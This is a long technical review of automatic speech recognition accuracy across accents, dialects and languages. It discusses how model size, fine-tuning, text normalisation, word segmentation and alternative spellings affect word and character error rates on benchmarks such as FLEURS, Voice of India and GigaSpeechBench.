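On this test, the larger Qwen and Granite models had lower error rates than the smaller ones on all 14 accents, but the relative gap between accents changed little. The worst accent's WER was 2.2 times that of General US English for both sizes of Qwen, and 2.4 and 2.5 times for the two sizes of Granite.

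Model size has a less consistent effect on read speech. In tests by Ginjala and colleagues on Common Voice, the gap between the highest and lowest accent error rates fell from 7.0 percentage points in the smaller Qwen model to 3.6 in the larger one, but rose from 7.3 to 11.8 points for Granite. The larger Granite model had an error rate of 16.1% on African accents, against 10.0% for the smaller one.

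The best evidence that a gap can close also comes from their study. On Fair-Speech's prompts, Whisper's WER was 8.1 points higher for Black speakers than for white speakers in the small version, 2.6 points higher in the medium version and 0.8 points higher in Large v3. From the small version to Large v3, WER fell from 18.6% to 10.2% for Black speakers and only from 10.5% to 9.4% for white speakers. But Large v3 was also the version that did worse on Indian accents, so a smaller gap for one group did not guarantee a smaller gap for another.

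### Size or accented speech

If scale worked by teaching a model to cope with the features of a dialect, those features should cause fewer extra errors in larger models. Mojarad and Tang (2026) tested this in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, using 10,036 stretches of interview speech by 223 speakers in CORAAL. They studied dropping the last consonant of a cluster, as in "tes'" for "test", and leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy". Leaving out the verb had a larger effect on the WER of the whole utterance, while dropping the consonant mainly affected the transcription of that one word. When both features occurred together, their effects added up without clearly reinforcing each other.

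The researchers compared two sizes of Wav2Vec2, with 95 million and 317 million parameters, and two versions of an older kind of recogniser, trained on 250 and 2,500 hours of speech. In each pair, the version with more parameters or training data had a lower overall WER, but the extra errors linked to the two features did not consistently shrink.

This counts against the idea that scale alone is enough, but only at small scales, because the fifth system was the smallest English version of Whisper and none of the five is close to the size of current models. The labels for dropped consonants are also unreliable. The software that assigned them agreed with one human annotator on 64% of the words and with another on 41%, and the two annotators agreed with each other on only 60%. Mislabelled words make the two pronunciations look more alike, so any change in the effect of dropping a consonant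 is harder to detect. The labels for missing verbs are much more reliable because the researchers checked them by hand.

*AfriSpeech-MultiBench* is weaker evidence on the same point. It found that larger open models were only marginally better than smaller ones on some kinds of African-accented speech and worse on conversations. The conversations are the long recordings on which several large models failed almost completely, so the comparison is little help in judging the effect of accent.

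Adding accented speech to the training data narrows the accent gap more dependably than using a larger model. In *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025) tested Whisper models on the Edinburgh corpus of video calls, which they divided into 26 accents. The macro-average WER was 96.0% for the smallest model and 58.3% for the largest, but the gap between the best and worst accents only fell from 124 to 114 percentage points. Fine-tuning the largest model on recordings from the same corpus cut the average to 26.7% and the gap to 30.1 points.

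The starting figures are suspiciously high, since the best model tested by the corpus's creators had an average WER of 19.7%. A gap above 100 points means that at least one accent had a WER above 100%, which requires many inserted words. Part of the improvement may therefore come from stopping the model from generating long runs of extra words, or from learning the corpus's transcription conventions.

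Swain and colleagues also tried training methods designed for fairness. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the average training error, while one alternative, Group-DRO, minimises the error of whichever accent is currently worst:

training error = the highest average error of any accent group.

On the largest Whisper, this gave an average word error rate of 33.3% and a gap of 37.6 points, both worse than ordinary fine-tuning. A combination of several methods had the lowest average, 24.1%, but its gap of 30.8 points was no smaller than that of ordinary fine-tuning. For that model, the accented recordings mattered far more than the choice of training method.

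Fine-tuning also narrowed the gap in *Mind the Accent Gap* (October 2026), a study of voice assistants for finance that divides speakers into Scottish, southern English, other British and non-British groups. For NVIDIA's Nemotron Streaming, the difference between the best- and worst-recognised groups fell from 2.3 to 1.5 points, and the average WER fell from 18.2% to 16.1%. For Parakeet, the difference fell from 2.7 to 1.7 points, but the average hardly changed.

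The untuned models in that study differed from each other more than fine-tuning changed any of them. Cohere's model had a WER spread of 1.6 points across accents. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B had a spread of 9.4 points when it received the audio in chunks, mostly because its WER for Scottish speakers was 22.2%. On AppTek's conversations, the same Qwen model had the lowest WER for Scottish speakers of the 12 models tested, at 11.1%.

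## Why error rates do not compare across languages

All the accent comparisons so far were within English, where each group's words have about the same length and follow the same spelling rules. Word length and spelling rules differ between languages, so a system can have a much higher WER in one language than in another without mishearing more of the speech. Some scoring rules also hide its mistakes.

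### Long words

Turkish often uses one word where English uses several. "Evlerimizden" means "from our houses", but if a speech recogniser drops the last letter, it becomes "evlerimizde", which means "in our houses". The table gives the error rates for this mistake and its English equivalent.

| | Spoken | Transcribed | WER | CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | evlerimizden | evlerimizde | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 12 (8%) |
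| English | from our houses | in our houses | 1 of 3 (33%) | 4 of 13 (31%) |

The character error rate (CER) applies the WER formula to characters:

CER = (substituted + deleted + inserted characters) / characters in the reference transcript.

The table does not count spaces as characters, though some testers do. The meaning changes in the same way in both languages, yet WER is three times as high for Turkish and CER is nearly four times as high for English.

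Over a longer text, long words give a system more chances to go wrong. If it gets each character wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a word of L characters contains an error is

1 − (1 − p)^L.

If each letter independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that a word contains an error is 9.6% for five-letter words and 21.5% for twelve-letter words. Real errors tend to cluster, which narrows the difference but does not remove it.

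The word count of a spelled-out number also varies by language. Kacprzak and Fraś count one word for "1984" in German, three in English and six in French. A system that transcribes it as "1985" gets one word out of one wrong in German, but one out of six in French.

Many African languages also build long words. In Luganda or Shona, a single word can contain the subject, tense and object, which is why *WAXAL* (2026), a collection of African speech, reports CER alongside WER. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (Gatere, 2026) adapted an NVIDIA model to several Kenyan languages and measured a WER of 43.0% for Kikuyu and 34.0% for Dholuo. The CERs, calculated without spaces, were 7.8% and 8.1%. Kikuyu's WER was therefore nine points higher than Dholuo's, although its CER was slightly lower. The two test sets contain different recordings, so these results can't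 establish which language the system handles better.

### Scripts without spaces

Chinese, Japanese and Thai writers do not put spaces between words. A scoring program that relies on spaces will treat a whole sentence as one word, so a single wrong character makes the WER 100%. To avoid this, testers can use a word segmenter, a program that divides text into words. But different segmenters divide the same text differently, much as one English writer might write "healthcare" and another "health care". A segmenter may also divide the output differently from the reference, which adds errors that the speech recogniser did not make.

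In *Lenient Evaluation of Japanese Speech Recognition*, Karita, Sproat and Ishikawa (2023) measured a word error rate (WER) of 11.6% and a character error rate (CER) of 9.6% on Japanese voice searches. They attribute the difference largely to the segmenter, the software that splits text into words. AIResearch's description of the Thai model *wav2vec2-large-xlsr-53-th* has columns for two WERs from different segmenters, a syllable error rate and a CER.

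Most researchers avoid the problem by counting characters for these languages. The Whisper paper, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), describes putting a space between every character in Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Lao and Burmese before calculating WER, so the result is a character error rate (CER). Mansoor and colleagues likewise scored English by words and Mandarin by characters. This is reasonable within each language, but putting both kinds of score in one column mixes two measures.

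Using character error rate (CER) for every language would not make the units equal either, because a Chinese character usually stands for a syllable with its own meaning, while an English letter usually stands for at most one sound.

### The case for counting characters

*Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation* (K, Gopinath and colleagues, 2024) argues that character error rate (CER) should be the main measure for multilingual systems, or at least accompany word error rate (WER). It gives pairs of equally correct versions of the same sentence. In Māori, for example, the word for computer can be written "rorohiko" or "roro hiko". In a five-word sentence, that difference alone gives a WER of 40% but a CER of only 4.2%. Writing a Chinese sentence in traditional instead of simplified characters gives a WER of 100% and a CER of 37.5%. The pairs were chosen to show the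 contrast, so the figures do not indicate how often it occurs.

Researchers compared word error rate (WER) and character error rate (CER) with human judgement. Four systems transcribed 50 recordings in each of three languages, English, Malayalam and Arabic, and 20 speakers of each language rated the transcripts from 1 to 5. The researchers ranked the four transcripts of each recording by rating, by WER and by CER. The CER rankings agreed more closely with the ratings in all three languages, with an average rank correlation of 0.75 against 0.70 for WER in English, 0.51 against 0.47 in Malayalam and 0.46 against 0.41 in Arabic.

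These small but consistent advantages support using CER to choose between transcripts of the same sentence. Comparing languages would require testing whether a CER of 10% is as bad for a reader in Malayalam as in English, which the experiment did not do.

The choice of unit can greatly change such a comparison. Chen, Adeleke and Downey (2026), in *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages*, trained small recognisers for English, Yoruba and Uneme, an endangered Nigerian language, on top of the same pretrained speech model. Besides WER and CER, they calculated a feature error rate, which treats each sound as a set of properties, such as whether the speaker rounds their lips, and counts only the share of those properties that the recogniser gets wrong.

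| Language | WER | CER | Feature error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 51.1% | 16.7% | 14.4% |
| Yoruba | 78.8% | 30.5% | 15.1% |
| Uneme | 99.7% | 46.1% | 26.7% |

The Yoruba recogniser's error rate is 1.5 times the English one by words and 1.8 times by characters, but almost the same by features.

A low CER can also hide serious errors. Pitch distinguishes words in Yoruba, where "ọkọ" means husband, "ọkọ́" hoe and "ọkọ̀" vehicle. A wrong tone mark changes the word but adds very little to CER. Chen and colleagues' best Yoruba recogniser got 37% of the tones wrong. In *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages*, Bhogale, Javed and colleagues (2026) argue that correcting one character on an Indian-language keyboard can mean retyping the whole word, so CER may understate the work left to the user.

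### Rules that delete vowels

Text normalisation can also distort comparisons between languages. Whisper's rules for English cover contractions, spelling and numbers. Its developers say they lacked the linguistic knowledge to write equivalent rules for other languages, so they used a basic set that lowercases text and replaces punctuation, symbols and "marks" with spaces.

The Unicode standard, which assigns a code to every character, has a category called "Mark" that includes the vowel signs of Indian scripts. In Hindi, दिन (din) means "day", दीन (dīn) means "poor" and दान (dān) means "donation". The rules turn all three into the same two consonants, द न, so a system that writes "donation" for "day" is not charged with an error. The rules also split each of these words in two, which increases the number of words in the reference, so each remaining error adds less to the error rate. Finnish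 letters such as ä are kept because the program first combines a letter and its accent into one character.

Manohar, Pillai and Sherly (2024), in *What is lost in Normalization*, measured its effect on FLEURS, a set of read sentences in 102 languages. They scored the small version of Whisper, and versions of it fine-tuned for each language, with and without the normalization rules. The table shows how much the rules lowered WER, in percentage points.

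| Language | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Finnish | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Hindi | 21.9 | 10.7 |
| Tamil | 41.5 | 21.3 |
| Malayalam | 152.2 | 34.1 |

Part of each reduction is legitimate, since the rules also remove punctuation. The English and Finnish figures suggest that removing punctuation accounts for about three to five points. Most of the rest comes from deleted vowels and extra spaces. For the original model, the rules reverse the order of Hindi and Tamil. Its WER was 86.9% for Hindi and 93.3% for Tamil without the rules, but 65.0% for Hindi and 51.8% for Tamil with them.

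Manohar and colleagues report that Meta and the speech company AssemblyAI adopted the same rules for some of their models, so the problem is not limited to Whisper's results. An earlier paper, *Comparison of Multilingual Self-Supervised and Weakly-Supervised Speech Pre-Training* (2023), found that the added spaces lowered WER much more than CER, and warned that the true WER for several languages could be higher than published. It treated its comparisons between models as fair because it applied the same rules to all of them. That is mostly right, but a model that makes many vowel errors would still benefit more from the rules than one that makes few.

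Some later evaluations use language-specific rules. For example, *Script collapse in multilingual ASR* describes removing only punctuation and digits from Indic text. *WAXAL* replaces the two dots that traditionally separate words in Amharic and Tigrinya with a space, because deleting them would fuse neighbouring words and inflate WER.

According to Kacprzak and Fraś, NVIDIA's multilingual evaluations and the Open ASR Leaderboard still rely on Whisper's text normalisation rules, which convert spelled-out numbers to digits only in English. Converting these numbers in both the references and Whisper's output lowered its WER from 15.3% to 13.3% on Polish parliamentary recordings, but by only 0.6 points on English parliamentary speeches. Here the missing rule makes performance outside English look worse than it is.

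### More than one correct spelling

Many dialects have no official spelling. Egyptians can write "I told him" in at least four ways, some as one word and some as two. For *WERd* (2017), Ali, Nakov and colleagues asked five native speakers to transcribe the same two hours of Egyptian Arabic broadcasts. Even after the researchers unified common letter variants, most pairs of transcripts differed by about 15%. One system's WER ranged from 42.9% to 48.9% depending on whose transcript served as the reference.

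Multi-reference WER counts a word as correct if it matches any of the transcripts. On these recordings it was 25.3%. Spelling accounts for only part of the drop, because some transcribers also left out filler words and some wrote foreign names in Latin letters. The drop was smaller in a public competition on Egyptian YouTube videos, for which *Speech Recognition Challenge in the Wild* (2017) reports an average WER of 63.2% against four separate transcripts and 58.0% against all four together.

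Transcribing everything several times is expensive, so Ali and colleagues also tried a cheaper method. They collected 11 million pairs of alternative spellings from Arabic tweets and had the scoring program accept either spelling in a pair. This gave error rates of 34% to 38%, much lower than ordinary WER. But the same program gave 37% to 42% without the alternative spellings, so accepting them lowered the rate by only about three points.

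A system can also score worse because its training data followed different spelling conventions from the test set. Hamed (2026), in *What Is in a WER*, tested versions of Whisper on Sudanese Arabic, including some fine-tuned on a Sudanese collection. In that collection the word for "and", a single letter, is written separately, while the transcribers of one test set usually attached it to the next word. Unifying this and other conventions lowered WER by 4.9 to 7.1 points for the original models and by 10.8 to 12.7 points for the fine-tuned ones. One fine-tuned model went from five points behind the original Whisper Large v3 to slightly ahead, though chance could explain either difference.

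Character error rate (CER) only partly solves this problem. The Japanese word "dame" (not allowed) can be written in any of three scripts, and the versions share no characters, so a correct transcription can count as an error. When Karita and colleagues accepted valid alternative spellings, the CER for voice searches fell from 9.6% to 7.2%. Human raters found 95.4% of the alternatives acceptable.

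### Orthographically informed word error rate

Bhogale, Javed and colleagues developed a similar method for 22 Indian languages, which they call orthographically informed WER (OIWER). For each sentence, a language model lists acceptable alternatives in place, and native speakers correct the list. In their English illustration, the reference accepts "coloured" or "colored", "passbook" or "pass book", and an account number in words or digits. The scoring program then uses whichever combination is closest to the output:

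OIWER = the lowest WER against any accepted version of the reference.

The table shows the effect on one model, a version of NVIDIA's Canary fine-tuned on Indian speech.

| Language | WER | OIWER |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 13.2% | 8.9% |
| Gujarati | 14.6% | 9.7% |
| Tamil | 27.0% | 17.2% |
| Malayalam | 30.1% | 16.0% |

When errors were measured by OIWER instead of WER, the gap between Hindi and Malayalam shrank from 17 points to 7, and Malayalam went from worse than Tamil to slightly better. Across all 22 languages, the model's average error rate fell by 6.3 points. Differences between systems also shrank. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 18.1 points behind Canary by WER and 11.5 by OIWER.

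To estimate how many of the remaining errors were real, the researchers asked transcribers to correct only what was wrong in Canary's output. The corrected transcripts differed from the original human ones by an average WER of 20.4%, because of spelling, mistakes by the original transcribers and unclear audio. OIWER was still 6.9 points higher on average than the error rate measured against the corrected transcripts. The latter may be too low, however, because people who correct a machine's output can overlook its mistakes.

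Voice of India, a benchmark of phone conversations in 15 Indian languages, uses OIWER for its official scores, and its scoring program, *voi_oiwer*, is public. *Building Voice of India* (2026), by Josh Talks, the company that ran the project, gives the example of the film star Amitabh Bachchan. His first name has six accepted spellings and his surname has eight, which makes 48 accepted versions of the full name. Accepting alternative spellings lowered the error rates of the systems it compares by roughly two to six percentage points. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe fell from 40.3% to about 34%.

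The lists of valid alternatives can introduce bias. For *Voice of India*, Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash, one of the tested systems, the human transcript and every system's output, and asked it for valid alternatives. Where at least four of the eight best systems agreed on wording that was not on the list, the researchers considered adding it, and human reviewers checked the cases where the meaning differed most. This catches omissions, but it also makes mistakes shared by the leading systems more likely to be accepted than mistakes made by a single system. OIWER also still counts whole words, so a wrong ending on a long Malayalam word adds as much to the error rate as a completely wrong word.

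### Comparisons that hold up

Error rates are safest for comparing two systems on the same recordings in one language, because word length and script affect both systems alike. Close results still depend on how each system formats its transcripts. Khaled, Abd-Elnaser and colleagues (2026), in *Sada-ASR*, report that their company's Arabic system beat Microsoft's by 1.8 points on the company's own test. Microsoft's system writes numbers as digits and English words in Latin letters, which the reference transcripts often do not. On clips without numbers or Latin letters, the lead was 0.7 points. They also note that a public Arabic leaderboard changed its scoring rules in July 2026 without rescoring older entries, so scores on it may not all follow the same rules.

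One system's error rates for two groups who speak the same language are also comparable, provided the groups say similar things in similar conditions and the transcribers spell both groups' speech the same way. The last condition is hard to meet when one group speaks a dialect without a standard spelling. Some of that group's extra errors may then be valid spellings that the reference transcript does not contain.

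Comparing error rates between languages needs care. FLEURS speakers read translations of the same sentences, which removes differences in content, but the translations still differ in word length and spelling. Testers can reduce these effects by using scoring rules written for each language, accepting valid alternative spellings and reporting CER as well as WER. Even then, a difference of a few percentage points between two languages means very little. A difference is more credible if it appears on several measures. In Chen and colleagues' results, the recogniser had higher word, character and feature error rates on Uneme than on Yoruba. But the Uneme recordings were interviews and stories from fieldwork, while the Yoruba ones were read sentences, so the difference may not be due to the language alone.

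## Error rates across languages and their dialects

Word length and spelling rules can distort a comparison between two languages by ten points or more, but some gaps are too large to explain this way. Scribe v2, a commercial system from ElevenLabs, has a WER of 2.3% for German on the Open ASR Leaderboard. Other researchers measured its WER at 23% on Telugu phone calls and 60% on videos from Morocco. Part of the difference arises because the German recordings are read sentences and the others are unscripted. Of these three figures, the leaderboard shows only the German one.

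### Five European languages

In March 2026 the leaderboard's multilingual track covered German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, and the leading systems had average word error rates between 2.7% and 5%. The table compares some of these averages, from Srivastav and colleagues, with the same systems' averages in the main English ranking.

| System | English average | Five-language average |
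|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 5.83% | 2.67% |
| AssemblyAI Universal 3 Pro | 6.21% | 3.23% |
| Voxtral Small | 6.62% | 3.70% |
| Cohere Transcribe | 5.42% | 3.83% |
| Meta Omnilingual ASR 7B v2 | 8.14% | 4.39% |
| Whisper Large v3 | 7.44% | 4.81% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 5.76% | 5.11% |

All 11 systems with both averages listed did better on the five languages than on English, probably because the multilingual track contains only read speech, while the English ranking includes meetings and earnings calls. The choice of languages also favours low error rates, since all five use the Latin alphabet and have plenty of recorded speech for training. Each language has a single column, so the German figure doesn't show how well the systems recognise Swiss German, which many Swiss people speak every day and which has no standard spelling.

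Supporting more languages seems to reduce accuracy in English slightly. When NVIDIA's Parakeet went from one language in v2 to 25 in v3, its average English word error rate rose from 6.05% to 6.32%. When NVIDIA's Canary 1B went from four languages to 25, its average rose from 6.50% to 7.15%. However, Parakeet v3 made fewer errors than v2 on AppTek's call-centre recordings. Still, a developer who wants to rank highly in English has little reason to add languages. Of the top ten systems in March, only Qwen3-ASR (52 languages) and Scribe v2 (more than 90) supported more than 14.

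Hugging Face has since added the Hindi test that Bezzam and colleagues announced, which has recordings from many speakers and districts rather than long recordings of a few people. The test uses OIWER, which accepts alternative spellings, so its results cannot be compared with those in the five European columns. Most of the year's other additions were English recordings.

*Position* attributes gaps like these to the leaderboards' incentives. It argues that paying customers in richer countries can press a leaderboard to correct its failures, while users in the Global South lack that leverage. The Hindi set suggests local effort can partly make up for this, because nine of the announcement's ten authors had also worked on Voice of India, the benchmark of Indian phone conversations.

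### What covering 1,600 languages means

*Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of Meta models that covers more than 1,600 languages, over 500 of which no earlier system supported. In March 2026 the highest-ranked of these models was 53rd on the English ranking, behind Whisper Large v3 and Qwen3-ASR, but it was ahead of both on the five European languages.

To assess so many languages at once, Keren and colleagues sorted them by how much transcribed speech the model had trained on. They then counted the languages in which the model's character error rate (CER) was below 10%.

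| Transcribed training speech | Languages | Mean CER | Languages with CER below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 hours | 249 | 3.1% | 236 (95%) |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | under 5% | 841 (95%) |
| Less than 10 hours | 546 | 18.0% | 195 (36%) |

Of the 1,676 languages, 1,272 (76%) had error rates under 10%. Of the remaining 404 languages, 351 had less than ten hours of training speech.

The average character error rate was 2.0% for 83 languages of the Amazon basin, 9.1% for 209 Indo-European languages (the family that includes English, Hindi and Russian), and highest, at 11.8%, for Afro-Asiatic languages such as Arabic and Hausa. The model is unlikely to have learned Amazonian languages better than European ones, and the choice of recordings is a more plausible explanation for the difference.

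For 1,143 languages, Keren and colleagues could test on mostly religious recordings from Meta's earlier MMS project. Counting only languages it had trained on, one variant of the model had a character error rate of 2.9% on those recordings and 20.3% on recordings that Meta had commissioned from native speakers. The commissioned recordings cover languages with less training data, so the two rates are not directly comparable. But some of the very low error rates may mainly reflect how well the model transcribes scripture readings.

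A model can nominally support a language and still recognise it poorly. Whisper nominally supports 99 languages, and Keren and colleagues tested Large v3 on the 81 of them that are in FLEURS. Its average character error rate (CER) was 22.6%, against 5.6% for Meta's largest model, mostly because Whisper does very badly on many languages with little training data. Meta's model was better in 65 of the 81 languages, including 24 of the 34 that rank among the world's 50 most spoken, so Whisper remains a good choice for several large languages. On audiobooks in eight well-resourced languages, Whisper had a slightly lower CER, at 2.0% against 2.4%.

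Meta's figures apply when the model is told which language to expect. Without that information, such models sometimes write in the wrong script, which makes nearly every character an error. For a language outside the 1,600, a user can supply a few recordings with transcripts as examples. Keren and colleagues tried this on 32 languages they had left out of training. With ten examples, the average CER was 14.4%, compared with 26.3% for the better of two ordinary models that received no examples.

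### One wrong character in ten

A system with a character error rate (CER) below 10% can still get a large share of words wrong. Gatere's Dholuo system, built from a model for Kenyan Swahili, had a CER of 9.6% with spaces counted. That is a success by Meta's threshold, but the system got about a third of the words wrong.

Some of these errors are minor. The Dholuo system wrote "gi uso" for "giuso", which counts as two word errors. A reader would probably understand it, but a search of the transcript for "giuso" would not find it. Other errors garble the words, as when "cashew nuts", which Dholuo speakers borrow from English, came out as something like "cashonarts".

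Gatere's unfinished system for Kalenjin, another Kenyan language, had a WER of 68.7%. The true rate is probably higher, because Gatere removed utterances of fewer than three words and any that contained digits from the test, and some test recordings were also in the set used to choose between versions of the model. Gatere consulted the Dholuo, Kikuyu and Kalenjin test sets repeatedly, so all three influenced development.

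The Kenyan results also show that a moderate amount of data does not guarantee accurate recognition. Gatere had 151 hours of training speech for Kalenjin, 182 for Kikuyu and 207 for Dholuo, which would place all three in Meta's best-resourced group. Further rounds of training on the same kind of data, with stricter spelling rules, lowered the Kikuyu WER from 53.4% to 43.0%. The Kenyan systems also transcribe speech as it arrives, with only about a second of later audio to go on, which is harder than transcribing a finished recording.

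### Recordings from YouTube

Independent tests are useful because developers may have tuned their models to well-known sets such as FLEURS. For *GigaSpeechBench*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected unscripted speech from YouTube videos, mostly from the past year so that models were unlikely to have trained on them. They gathered 20 hours for each of 14 languages and regions: seven Arabic-speaking countries, five Southeast Asian languages, Japanese and Korean. A professional company transcribed the recordings by hand.

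They tested many of the same systems on FLEURS. The table shows WER in percent for two of these systems, except for Korean and Japanese, where it shows CER.

| Language | Scribe v2, FLEURS | Scribe v2, YouTube | Whisper Large v3, FLEURS | Whisper Large v3, YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 2.7 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 18.2 |
| Thai | 6.3 | 13.9 | 8.6 | 27.0 |
| Indonesian | 2.9 | 22.9 | 6.2 | 27.4 |
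| Filipino | 7.5 | 27.2 | 11.0 | 30.9 |
| Malay | 3.9 | 38.5 | 7.7 | 46.2 |
| Arabic (Egypt) | 13.5 | 44.4 | 11.0 | 69.8 |
| Korean | 3.8 | 11.8 | 4.7 | 18.5 |
| Japanese | 2.4 | 30.0 | 5.3 | 39.3 |

Error rates rose from FLEURS to YouTube for every language, but by very different amounts. Scribe v2 was about as good at Malay as at Vietnamese on FLEURS, but on YouTube it made nearly four times as many errors in Malay as in Vietnamese. A buyer who relied on FLEURS would therefore expect too few errors and misjudge which users would have the most trouble.

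Some of this error comes from the type of recording, since unscripted YouTube videos are hard to transcribe in English too. Tu and colleagues' benchmark includes six English accents, and Scribe v2's WER on them ranged from 11.8% for Indian speakers to 36.4% for Scots, much the same range as for the five Southeast Asian languages. Whisper did somewhat better on the English accents (7.9% to 27.2%) than on the Southeast Asian languages (18.2% to 46.2%). The benchmark has no recordings of Mainstream US English for comparison.

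The Japanese result needs particular caution. Scribe v2's CER in Japanese was 18.8% on Common Voice, eight times its rate on FLEURS, although both test sets consist of read sentences. Japanese words often have several valid spellings in different scripts, so much of the variation between test sets may come from which spellings the transcribers chose. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that native-speaking experts could still improve the study's text normalisation for the less-studied languages.

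Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen and FunASR systems, and those systems had the lowest error rate for 11 of the 14 languages and regions. This is a reason to be careful about the ranking, but less so about how difficult the speech was to recognise overall. Even the best system had a word error rate of 25.2% in Malay and 23.7% in Filipino.

### Phone calls in fifteen Indian languages

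Voice of India is larger, with 536 hours of phone conversations by 36,691 people. Bhogale and colleagues recruited speakers from across India, including rural areas, and had pairs of them talk about everyday topics. They divided the country into 139 regional clusters and sampled recordings in proportion to each cluster's population. The table shows OIWER in percent for four of the 14 systems. Sarvam is an Indian AI company.

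| Language | Sarvam Audio | Scribe v2 | Amazon Transcribe | Omnilingual 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 5.0 | 7.7 | 6.8 | 13.7 |
| Bengali | 6.1 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 22.8 |
| Marathi | 9.4 | 12.9 | 11.3 | 26.3 |
| Odia | 14.0 | 20.7 | 17.9 | 72.6 |
| Tamil | 14.2 | 20.4 | 19.3 | 43.1 |
| Telugu | 18.2 | 23.0 | 19.7 | 50.7 |
| Malayalam | 18.9 | 23.0 | 28.2 | 52.0 |
| Chhattisgarhi | 17.6 | 20.3 | 32.9 | 26.3 |
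| Bhojpuri | 20.9 | 23.5 | 36.0 | 31.4 |
| Maithili | 24.8 | – | – | 48.2 |

Bhogale and colleagues treat a 20% error rate as a rough limit for practical use, and no system stayed below it in all 15 languages. Sarvam's system, the best overall, exceeded it in Bhojpuri and Maithili.

Meta's Omnilingual model looks much weaker here than in Meta's own results, which give an average CER of 7.3% for 22 Dravidian languages, the family that includes Tamil, Telugu and Malayalam. Part of the difference arises because WER penalises errors in these languages' long words much more heavily than CER does. The model's broad language coverage helped in some cases, as it made fewer errors than Amazon's system in Chhattisgarhi and Bhojpuri, although it made twice as many in Hindi.

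Some commercial systems failed outright in some languages. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini Transcribe had an error rate of 19.6% in Hindi but 295.9% in Gujarati. AssemblyAI's Universal exceeded 100% in six languages, although a related product, Universal 3 Pro, came second on the leaderboard's European track. Bhogale and colleagues attribute the extreme rates to systems misidentifying the language or inventing text.

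The transcription method may have favoured Indic Conformer, an open Indian model that was one of the systems tested. For Assamese, Odia, Urdu and Maithili, annotators started from drafts the model had produced. It came first or second in those four languages and fourth or lower in the other eleven. But the drafts went through several rounds of checking, and the model may just be good at those four languages.

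The scores also depend on the date and version of the test. Josh Talks' *How well does ElevenLabs Scribe v2 understand Indian Speech?* reports error rates for the same system from 5.9% in Hindi to 19.6% in Telugu on this benchmark, compared with 7.7% and 23.0% in the April paper. ElevenLabs may have improved the system, or the list of accepted spellings may have grown. The gap between Hindi and Telugu is about 14 points in the Josh Talks results and about 15 in the April paper.

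### Several dialects under one label

A system's error rate for Hindi depends on whether Bhojpuri is counted as a dialect of Hindi or as a separate language. The 2011 Indian census classified Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi under Hindi, so Bhogale and colleagues used the Hindi setting when a system had none for them. Amazon's system had an error rate of 6.8% for standard Hindi and 36.0% for Bhojpuri. If a tenth of the words in a Hindi test were Bhojpuri, the system's overall error rate would be 9.7%, low enough to hide its poor performance on Bhojpuri.

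Bhogale and colleagues also mapped error rates by district, averaging four systems that support all 15 languages. Rates ranged from about 4% in Nainital, in the north, to about 44% in Mannarakkat, in Kerala. Most districts in the Hindi-speaking belt had rates below 10%, but rates were much higher in north Bihar, where many people speak Maithili or Bhojpuri. The map reflects differences between languages as well as dialects, since most people in Kerala speak Malayalam, whose long words raise the error rate.

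Error rates can be even higher for people who have moved away from their home region. Chhattisgarhi speakers living in Tamil Nadu, in the south, had error rates of 55% to 65%. The whole benchmark has only 349 Chhattisgarhi speakers, so that figure must come from very few people. Differences by gender, age and income were small by comparison. Systems did 3.1% to 4.3% better on women's speech than on men's, and somewhat worse on speakers aged 18 to 22 than on those over 45.

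Arabic shows the effect of grouping dialects under a single label most clearly. People across the Arab world write and broadcast in Modern Standard Arabic but converse in regional dialects that can differ greatly from it and from one another. The table gives WERs in percent for Tu and colleagues' YouTube recordings.

| Country | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Scribe v2 | Whisper Large v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
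| Syria | 13.8 | 14.7 | 19.1 |
| Saudi Arabia | 16.6 | 33.3 | 32.8 |
| Iraq | 28.5 | 38.7 | 51.0 |
| United Arab Emirates | 35.2 | 46.1 | 68.4 |
| Egypt | 37.1 | 44.4 | 69.8 |
| Algeria | 47.1 | 50.4 | 72.0 |
| Morocco | 51.3 | 60.1 | 91.9 |

Qwen's macro-average word error rate is 32.8%, but its rate is 19 points lower on Syrian recordings and 19 points higher on Moroccan ones. The order of the countries was fairly stable across the 15 systems that Tu and colleagues tested on Arabic. Fourteen had their highest error rate on the Moroccan recordings, and 12 had their lowest on the Syrian ones. Tu and colleagues criticise the public Open Universal Arabic ASR leaderboard for pooling three collections in a way that obscures results for individual dialects.

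Arabic dialects have no official spelling, and Tu and colleagues scored each recording against a single transcript, which inflates these error rates. But this affects Syrian Arabic too, so it is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 40 points between Syria and Morocco. The videos may explain more of the gap. The Syrian ones might contain more formal speech that is close to the standard language, and each set probably has a modest number of speakers. Moroccans and Algerians also often mix French into conversation.

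Public test sets would reveal little of this. Scribe v2 had a WER of 13.5% on the Arabic part of FLEURS, which Tu and colleagues label as Egyptian. The speakers were reading translated sentences, presumably in standard Arabic, so the recordings have Egyptian accents but very little Egyptian dialect.

Tu and colleagues tested systems on ten hours of speech from each of six regional varieties of Chinese. Chinese speakers usually call these varieties dialects, although a speaker of one often cannot understand another. Alibaba's FunASR-Realtime performed best on all six, with a character error rate (CER) of 6.1% for Cantonese (Yue), 17.0% for Wu, the variety of the Shanghai region, 19.9% for Xiang, 22.8% for Jin, 27.7% for Min and 43.2% for Gan. Whisper's CER was 39.8% for Cantonese and between 54% and 73% for the other five.

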